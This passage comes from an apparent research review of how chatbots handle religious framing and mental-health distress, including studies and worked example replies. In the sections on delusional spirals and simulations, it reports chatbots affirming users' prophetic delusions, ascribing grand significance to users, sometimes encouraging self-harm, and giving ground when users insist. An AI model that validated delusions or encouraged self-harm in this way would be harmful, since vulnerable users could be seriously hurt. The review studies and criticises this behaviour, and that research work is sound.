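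Attribution doesn't settle which position comes first or gets the most space. A woman who wants to become a rabbi will read an answer about Judaism differently depending on whether it opens with the Orthodox position or the Reform one. If she has asked for Orthodox sources, the Orthodox position should come first. Otherwise the chatbot could say that the movements differ and ask which one she belongs to.

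### Whether tailored answers shut people in

Critics worry that a chatbot that answers believers from within their own beliefs will cut them off from other ideas. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found some evidence of this in models' answers. It split real online discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them the models covered. The models covered fewer once the user had revealed a belief, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy.

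But an answer can be faithful to a user's tradition without flattering the user. Ansari's answer to the user who wanted to cut off a critical mother was faithful to Islam but unlikely to please. Traditions have rules that their members would like to avoid, so an accurate answer from within one can challenge the user more than the default does. Members of a tradition also disagree with each other, so a chatbot that showed a Muslim user how the schools of law differ would broaden her view without bringing in an outside perspective.

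The worry is more serious for chatbots that infer a user's beliefs and aim to keep people talking. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* warns that such chatbots could keep presenting views close to those a user has already expressed, and that separate chatbots for each sect could deepen divisions. Testing these predictions would require following users for months to see what they read, whom they talk to and whether their views narrow, and comparing them with people who use an ordinary chatbot. The comparison matters because a secular user who always gets therapeutic answers may be exposed to just as narrow a range of views, without having chosen it.

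How much a chatbot should add also depends on the question. If the woman in the care home example asks what Islamic scholars say, a paragraph on humanist ethics would be intrusive. But if she asks what she should do, and a setting from years ago limits the chatbot to Islamic sources, she may not realize that the setting still applies. The chatbot could say in one line that it is using her saved preference and offer to answer without it.

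## Mental health conversations

Framing matters most when a user is in distress, because people describe distress in the terms of their tradition. A woman whom a psychiatrist would diagnose with depression may say that God has turned away from her, that her ancestors are angry, or that she has lost her purpose. If a chatbot ignores those words and lists symptoms, its answer may be medically correct, but she may conclude that it hasn't understood her and end the conversation. Treating her words as symptoms is worse, because it implies that her faith is part of the illness. But a chatbot can also follow her terms too closely, for example by accepting her belief that God wants her dead.

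### What clinicians ask

Cultural and religious bias was a problem in psychiatry long before chatbots. *Religious and Spiritual Factors in Depression* reports that many religious people avoid secular therapy because they fear that therapists won't respect their beliefs. It cites a national survey of American psychiatrists, 56% of whom never, rarely or only sometimes asked depressed or anxious patients about religion. Those who did ask were often looking for a cause of the illness, not a source of help. *Clinical implementation of the DSM-5 cultural formulation interview* (Bäärnhielm, Rohlof and DeMarinis, 2024) warns that clinicians who overlook culture can misdiagnose patients or lose their trust.

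The American Psychiatric Association added the Cultural Formulation Interview to its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, in 2013. It has 16 core questions for the patient, a version for relatives and friends, and 12 supplementary modules, according to *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*. One module covers spirituality, religion and moral traditions. *Culture hidden in plain sight* lists the four subjects of the core questions: what the problem is, what caused it and what gives support, how the patient has coped so far, and what help the patient wants now. A patient might answer that she is under a curse, that an envious cousin is responsible, that her mosque supports her and that she wants to sleep. The clinician records this in the patient's own words and doesn't have to agree with it.

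There is little evidence that the interview improves care. Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, randomly assigned new psychiatric patients in Stockholm to the usual assessment with or without the interview. Among the 256 participants, 33.6% of the interview group were diagnosed with depression, compared with 27.9% of the others. The gap was wider among patients whose first language wasn't Swedish (42.1% and 26.1%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Different clinicians saw the two groups, which may explain part of the gap. The team also didn't independently check whether the extra diagnoses were correct or measure whether patients recovered.

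Clinicians also need to ask about religion because it can make distress worse. The psychologist Kenneth Pargament distinguishes helpful religious coping, such as seeking God's support or finding a purpose in suffering, from harmful religious coping, such as believing that God is punishing you or has abandoned you. In 2005 Gene Ano and Erin Vasconcelles combined 49 studies of people under stress. Helpful coping had a correlation of 0.33 with good psychological adjustment, and harmful coping had a correlation of 0.22 with poor adjustment. These correlations are modest and don't establish causation, since depression may itself lead someone to feel abandoned by God. But they suggest that knowing a user's religion isn't enough, because a suggestion to pray may comfort one Baptist and remind another that God doesn't seem to be listening.

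### Therapy adapted to a religion

Therapists can also build a client's religion into the treatment. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) helps people test and change the thoughts that keep them depressed or anxious. In a religious version, a client who thinks "I am worthless" might test that thought against a verse of scripture she trusts.

*Integrating clients' religion and spirituality within psychotherapy* (Captari, Hook and colleagues, 2018) combined 97 studies, with 7,181 participants, of therapy adapted to clients' religion or spirituality. The table shows the advantage of adapted therapy in standard deviations.

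| Adapted therapy compared with | Psychological benefit | Spiritual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Nonreligious therapies | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| The same therapy without the religious content | 0.13 | 0.34 |

An advantage of 0.33 means that the average client in adapted therapy did better than about 63% of clients in the other therapies. But those therapies could differ from adapted therapy in many ways besides religion. The last row is the fairest test, and its psychological benefit of 0.13 was not statistically significant. Captari and colleagues describe the two kinds of therapy as equally effective against distress, which is slightly too strong. The reported p-value implies a range of roughly −0.1 to 0.36, which includes both no benefit and a useful one.

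Harold Koenig, a psychiatrist at Duke University, ran one of the more careful trials of religious psychotherapy. *Religious versus Conventional Psychotherapy for Major Depression* (Koenig, 2012) describes the plan, which included Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu versions of cognitive behavioral therapy for people with depression and a chronic physical illness. His team published the results in 2015. The 132 participants had ten sessions, nearly all by telephone, and after 12 weeks the religious and conventional groups had improved about equally. The more religious participants did slightly better with the religious version, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). *Religion-Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a review of such trials, found no other new randomized trial in papers published from 2013 to 2017.

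Adapting therapy to a person's culture may therefore affect whether they accept it more than how well it works. *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* notes that for refugees and migrants, culturally adapted treatments have slightly larger effects and fewer dropouts. All this evidence comes from weeks of treatment by trained people, so it gives only indirect support for adding a verse to a chatbot's reply.

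### Testing chatbots on health and distress

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of pluralism in health care, contains little about distress. It uses 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions to test all three kinds of pluralism. For one situation, "Abstain from vaccination", a full answer would cover health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. The largest groups of items concern medical ethics, COVID-19 vaccines and sacrificing one person to save several. People checked a tenth of the items and judged that a fifth of those had nothing to do with health.

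ChatGPT covered 26.7% of the relevant values with no special instruction, 32.2% when asked for diverse views, and 18.1% with the community models from *Modular Pluralism*. In the post-trained versions of all eight models, asking for diverse views worked better than using the community models. The best score was 40.6%. The models are now old, though *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026) tested newer methods on the same questions.

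In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up hints about a user's culture. They invented 60 users from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. Each user kept some customs and rejected others, and revealed this over 18 conversations without naming a culture. The models then answered 52 real questions from health forums, and GPT-5.2 checked whether the advice suited the user.

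GPT-5.2 accommodated a custom in its advice only 6.5% of the time when the user kept it, but followed the user's wishes 51.7% of the time when the user rejected it. It scored 47.3% on rejected customs even without the earlier conversations, so most of that apparent success came from ignoring customs by default. Listing the user's preferences outright raised the rate for kept customs to 22.2%. The scoring was imperfect, since the GPT-5.2 judge matched human ratings only 62% to 64% of the time. It may also be too strict to score a single answer against a checklist of nearly every custom. Still, GPT-5.2 used hints from earlier conversations so poorly that a chatbot would do better to ask users which customs they keep.

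The language of a message can also change the advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave two older models a message from a friend who had no energy and couldn't concentrate. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's likelihood of recommending a therapist averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3's averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese. The researchers had told the models to answer as people from China or the United States would, so these aren't default answers. It also isn't clear which language produced better advice, because the Chinese answers may miss people who need treatment, or the English ones may send people to therapy who are only tired.

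*Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) used 625 real cases from Bangladesh, taken from Facebook posts, a television advice program and student questionnaires. It compared advice from three chatbots with advice from licensed clinical psychologists. A specially designed prompt brought the chatbots' advice closer to the psychologists'. Similarity to psychologists' advice is a reasonable standard for safety but a weaker one for religious framing, because psychologists may leave out the same things chatbots do.

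### How clinicians tell belief from delusion

The DSM-5 defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change when the evidence conflicts with them. Its glossary excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. Without that exclusion, a firm belief in the resurrection might qualify as a delusion.

Clinicians also look at how a belief began, how much of the day it takes up, how distressing it is, and whether the person still sleeps, eats and works. A Pentecostal who hears God during prayer, as others in her church do, and still goes to work is probably not ill. If she hasn't slept for four nights and hears God ordering her to stop eating, she needs a doctor urgently, and her pastor may be the first to say so.

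In a small 1999 study, the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and her colleagues gave questionnaires about unusual beliefs to Druids, Hare Krishnas and hospital patients with delusions. The Druids and Hare Krishnas endorsed about as many of these beliefs as the patients did, and with as much conviction, but they were less troubled by them and spent less time thinking about them. A belief's strangeness and the certainty with which someone holds it are therefore poor signs of illness on their own.

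The exception for shared beliefs favors established religions. It covers a Catholic who talks to a guardian angel, because a billion people share that faith, but not a solitary mystic whose beliefs are hers alone. Shared beliefs can also be dangerous, and whole groups have refused food or medicine because of them. A person can also be both devout and ill, with delusions that draw on a faith held since before the illness.

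A chatbot usually has only what the user types, while a clinician can also observe the patient and call a relative. The chatbot can ask about sleep and daily life, but it can't check the answers, so it shouldn't diagnose anyone. Unusual experiences are also too common to treat as emergencies in themselves. According to *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), about 6% of people have a delusion, a hallucination or a similar experience at some point in their lives.

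### Chatbots that confirm spiritual delusions

*Who's in Charge?* describes a group of real conversations in which users claimed to be prophets, shamans or God. The AI affirmed these claims with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy" and didn't suggest professional help. Users then built more elaborate beliefs on each confirmation.

KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* describes a Missouri man who came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that an approaching storm was apocalyptic. He drove into it to rescue people and disappeared. Searchers later found his car but not him. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions 43 cases, and in some of them users thought they were communicating with the universe or a higher power.

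*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite the religions. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. After messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged it or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The researchers sought out people who had been harmed, so these rates don't apply to users in general. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

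Cases like these can't show that a chatbot caused the delusion, because the start of a manic episode may well lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes a sequence in which ordinary use leads to a search for hidden patterns, then to a fixed belief and withdrawal from other people, and finally to action. The paper acknowledges that causality is hard to infer from the cases doctors have seen.

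Simulations allow a fairer comparison. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) based 30 invented users on 40 reported cases. Another model played these users in 16-turn conversations that moved from small talk to thoughts of self-harm or violence. Each user appeared in two versions with the same distress, one with a delusion and one without.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for a large Llama model and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. OLMo 3 directed users to help at least once during the dangerous final phase in 66% of the ordinary conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. Yet when asked, the models rated the user's distress nearly as high in the delusional conversations, so they could recognize the distress but often didn't direct the user to help. Delusions about spiritual or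 messianic missions produced the worst results.

Sympathy for the user's feelings did not explain the difference. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer offers of help in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) but slightly more in ordinary ones. This fits clinical guidance on what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging how an experience feels without agreeing that the belief is true.

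Having a model assess the user's distress before replying did not stop it from confirming delusions. It helped to have the model first look for a delusion and then work out how to respond, but OLMo 3 missed 80% of the delusional messages, and a small Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones as delusional. Such false flags would insult believers. The study has no comparison group of users with ordinary religious beliefs, so it can't show whether the safest models would also treat a Pentecostal's prayers as a warning sign.

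### An order for the reply

This research and clinical practice suggest that a chatbot should first check for danger, including suicide, violence, abuse, and going without sleep, food or essential medicine. It should then ask an open question about what gives the person support before making any religious suggestion, because the user may have no religion or may feel that God is the problem.

Next, the chatbot uses the person's own words without endorsing or disputing the belief behind them. It offers both clinical help and help from the person's tradition, so the person doesn't have to choose. Finally, it refers them to someone such as a doctor, relative, rabbi or friend. In an emergency, it should go straight from the danger check to the referral.

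| Step | Evidence from human care | Evidence from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Check for danger | Standard practice | Tested, with large differences between models |
| Ask what gives support | Tested as part of the cultural interview, with uncertain benefits | Apparently untested |
| Use the person's words without endorsing or disputing | Recommended for psychosis | Tested in simulations, where the best models mostly avoided endorsing delusions |
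| Offer clinical help with help from the tradition | Tested in therapy trials, where it reduced distress about as well as secular therapy | Tested for faithfulness to the tradition but apparently not for its effect on users |
| Refer to people | Standard practice | Researchers have counted referrals but not whether users follow them |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. *YAQIN* (2026), a prototype chatbot for Muslim women in Britain, uses a different sequence, in which each reply reflects the user's feelings, explains some psychology, cites commentary on the Quran and ends with a question. This works for women who have chosen a Muslim service, but a general-purpose chatbot has to ask before it quotes religious sources. None of *YAQIN*'s four parts checks for danger, so a separate safety system would have to do that.

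### A brother's presence at night

Suppose a user writes, "Since my brother died I feel him near me at night and I can't sleep." The message gives no hint of the user's beliefs, so a Catholic, an atheist and a spiritualist should all get much the same first reply:

"I'm so sorry about your brother. Many people feel that someone they've lost is close by, especially at night. When you feel him near, is it comforting, frightening or both? Have you had any thoughts of ending your life or of wanting to be with him? Has anyone, or anything you do or believe in, been helping? If you lie awake for more than 20 minutes or so, it can help to get up and do something quiet until you feel sleepy."

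The reply keeps the user's word "near" and avoids both "hallucination" and "visit". Its statement about other people is accurate. In 1971 the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees reported that almost half of 293 widowed people had sensed their dead spouse in some way, and most of those found it helpful. The question about wanting to be with him is necessary because the user could be thinking of suicide.

The Catholic answers that she used to pray with her brother. The chatbot can suggest praying for him, having a Mass said and talking to her priest, as well as seeing a doctor if the bad nights continue. If she asks whether he is really there, it can explain that the Church teaches that the dead live on and the living can pray for them, but that this doesn't tell her whether the presence she feels at night is him. It shouldn't suggest a medium, because the Catechism forbids consulting one.

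Kadous and colleagues tested a similar case. A woman whose mother had died 14 months earlier asked for a budget that would cover weekly sessions with a medium, and for retorts to silence a sister who called it a scam. Qwen3-235B supplied both, with a budget line that rose from $150 to $600. Both judges gave the answer the lowest score because it contradicted Catholic teaching. The user hadn't said she was Catholic, so that criticism is a little harsh. But whatever her religion, it was clear from her request that she was grieving, spending heavily and about to drive away her sister.

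The atheist replies that he believes his brother is gone and worries that he is losing his mind. The chatbot can tell him that the feeling is common after a death and doesn't by itself mean he is ill. He can accept the feeling without changing his beliefs. If he wants an explanation, the chatbot can say that his brain may still expect someone who was always around. "He's watching over you" would be a religious answer, and he has just said he doesn't believe that. A bereavement group or his brother's friends might also help.

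Spiritualists believe that the dead survive and can communicate with the living, often through mediums. Suppose a spiritualist tells a chatbot that her dead brother visits her but won't let her rest. The chatbot should neither correct her nor confirm the visits. It can ask whether people at her church know how to ask a spirit to leave her in peace at night, and suggest that she see a doctor about the sleeplessness. Consulting a medium may be an ordinary part of her religion, but the chatbot should still warn her about a stranger who charges $600 a month to calm her brother. It should not compose messages from the brother, even if she asks, because she might take them as real.

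If a voice tells any of the three to join the brother, that person needs urgent help, whatever they believe about where the voice comes from.

### Scruples, jinn and medication

Helpful answers can be a problem for users with religious scruples. A Catholic asks a chatbot whether a passing thought was a mortal sin, gets an accurate and kind answer, feels better for ten minutes and asks again. This may be scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which reassurance brings brief relief but feeds the next doubt. A priest is not always available, but a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, however often the user asks. Testing answers one at a time would miss the harm, because each answer might score well for faithfulness.

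The chatbot should answer once, point out that the user keeps asking the same question, and gently decline to repeat itself. It can suggest a therapist who treats obsessions and a single priest whose judgment the user agrees to accept. Catholic spiritual directors have long told scrupulous people to obey one confessor, and Muslim scholars tell people with *waswas*, or obsessive doubts, to ignore the doubt and finish the prayer. Both traditions therefore support the therapist's likely advice. However, a chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations can't tell when a user repeats a question across them.

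Another user says that a jinn is making him ill. Jinn are unseen beings described in the Quran, and many Muslims believe they can cause sickness. Wallin and colleagues warn that clinicians can mistake unfamiliar but healthy ways of expressing distress for mental disorder, and a chatbot could do the same. The chatbot should ask what happens and when. Waking up unable to move, with a weight on the chest, sounds like sleep paralysis, while blackouts might be epilepsy. The chatbot can mention these possibilities without taking a position on jinn. Many imams recommend both reciting the Quran and seeing a doctor. If the user fears that the doctor will laugh, the chatbot can help him write down what he wants to say. RAND suggests a similar use for AI, helping patients explain their spiritual needs. If a healer proposes to beat or starve him to drive out the jinn, the chatbot should say plainly that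 the healer is dangerous.

A third user wants to stop taking lithium and trust in prayer. The chatbot has to dispute her plan but not her faith. Stopping lithium suddenly can bring on a severe relapse, so it should advise her to call her prescriber today and keep taking it until they have spoken. It should also ask why she wants to stop. She may have side effects, object to the gelatin in a capsule, or be worried about fasting, and a doctor can often help with these. If her pastor told her to stop, another minister from her church might be able to help her more than the chatbot can. She may have the right to refuse treatment, but she should know the risk before she decides.

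A user may well push back. In tests by Kadous and colleagues, insistence ("you're judging me; everyone says it's fine") lowered every model's scores more than any other kind of pressure did. The drop was 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.62 for Qwen3-235B on a scale from −1 to +1. The scores measure faithfulness to a tradition, not medical safety, but a model that becomes less faithful under pressure may also give less safe medical answers. Developers should therefore test the second and third replies about medication as well as the first.

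### Leaving a controlling group

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her religious community, that the elders read her messages and that she feels sick with guilt. Referring her to her tradition for help could be dangerous, because she might turn first to the elders. The chatbot should ask whether anyone else can see the conversation, then whether she has somewhere to go, her own money and her identity papers, and whether children are involved. A domestic violence service may know more than a therapist about leaving safely.

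A chatbot talking with a woman who feels guilty about leaving a religious group doesn't need to call the group a cult. She may still love people in it and believe much of what it teaches, and an attack on the group could push her to defend it. The chatbot also shouldn't assume that she is giving up God. Kadous and colleagues found that models often treat guilt as something to relieve, whereas religious traditions tend to treat it as information from the conscience. Relieving the guilt could fail her if she feels it because she is leaving a younger sister behind, and treating it as conscience could fail her if she feels it only because the elders taught her to. It is better to ask her an open question about what she thinks the guilt means than to reassure her or call on her to repent.

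A benchmark that scores advice by how well it fits the user's professed faith would be hard to apply to this case. If the group counts as her tradition, the advice that fits best might be to stay. The benchmark's designers would have to decide whether an outsider may overrule the elders, and they should allow it when her safety is at stake.

### Telling a prophet no

The last user says that God has chosen him to save his city. He has slept six hours in four days and plans to resign tomorrow, and last week the chatbot told him that he was a prophet. The chatbot should first ask whether God has told him to hurt himself or anyone else, whether he is eating, and whether anyone knows where he is. It can say that this sounds exhausting and important to him. It should urge him to see a doctor today, put off the resignation, and call someone who knew him before the revelations began.

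Suppose a chatbot has spent a week agreeing with a user who believes he is a prophet, and he asks, "But you know I'm a prophet, don't you?" The chatbot can no longer just use his words without endorsing or disputing them, because after a week of agreement he will probably hear a vague reply as a yes. It should say that it has no way of knowing whether he is a prophet and that it was wrong to confirm it. It should also remove "prophet" from any stored profile of him, or the next conversation may repeat the mistake. It doesn't need to argue that God never speaks to anyone. His own religion probably has ways of testing such claims, usually slow ones that involve other people, and he may agree to wait if his imam or pastor asks him to, even if he would refuse a psychiatrist.

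In cases like this, safety has to take priority over pluralism, but only as far as the danger requires. The chatbot should respond to what the person may do or suffer, not to how strange the belief sounds, and apply the same standard to every tradition. Millions of people fast for religious reasons each year without needing a warning from a chatbot. But a man who has drunk nothing for two days needs a doctor, whether he believes an angel told him to stop drinking or is following a wellness influencer's cleanse.
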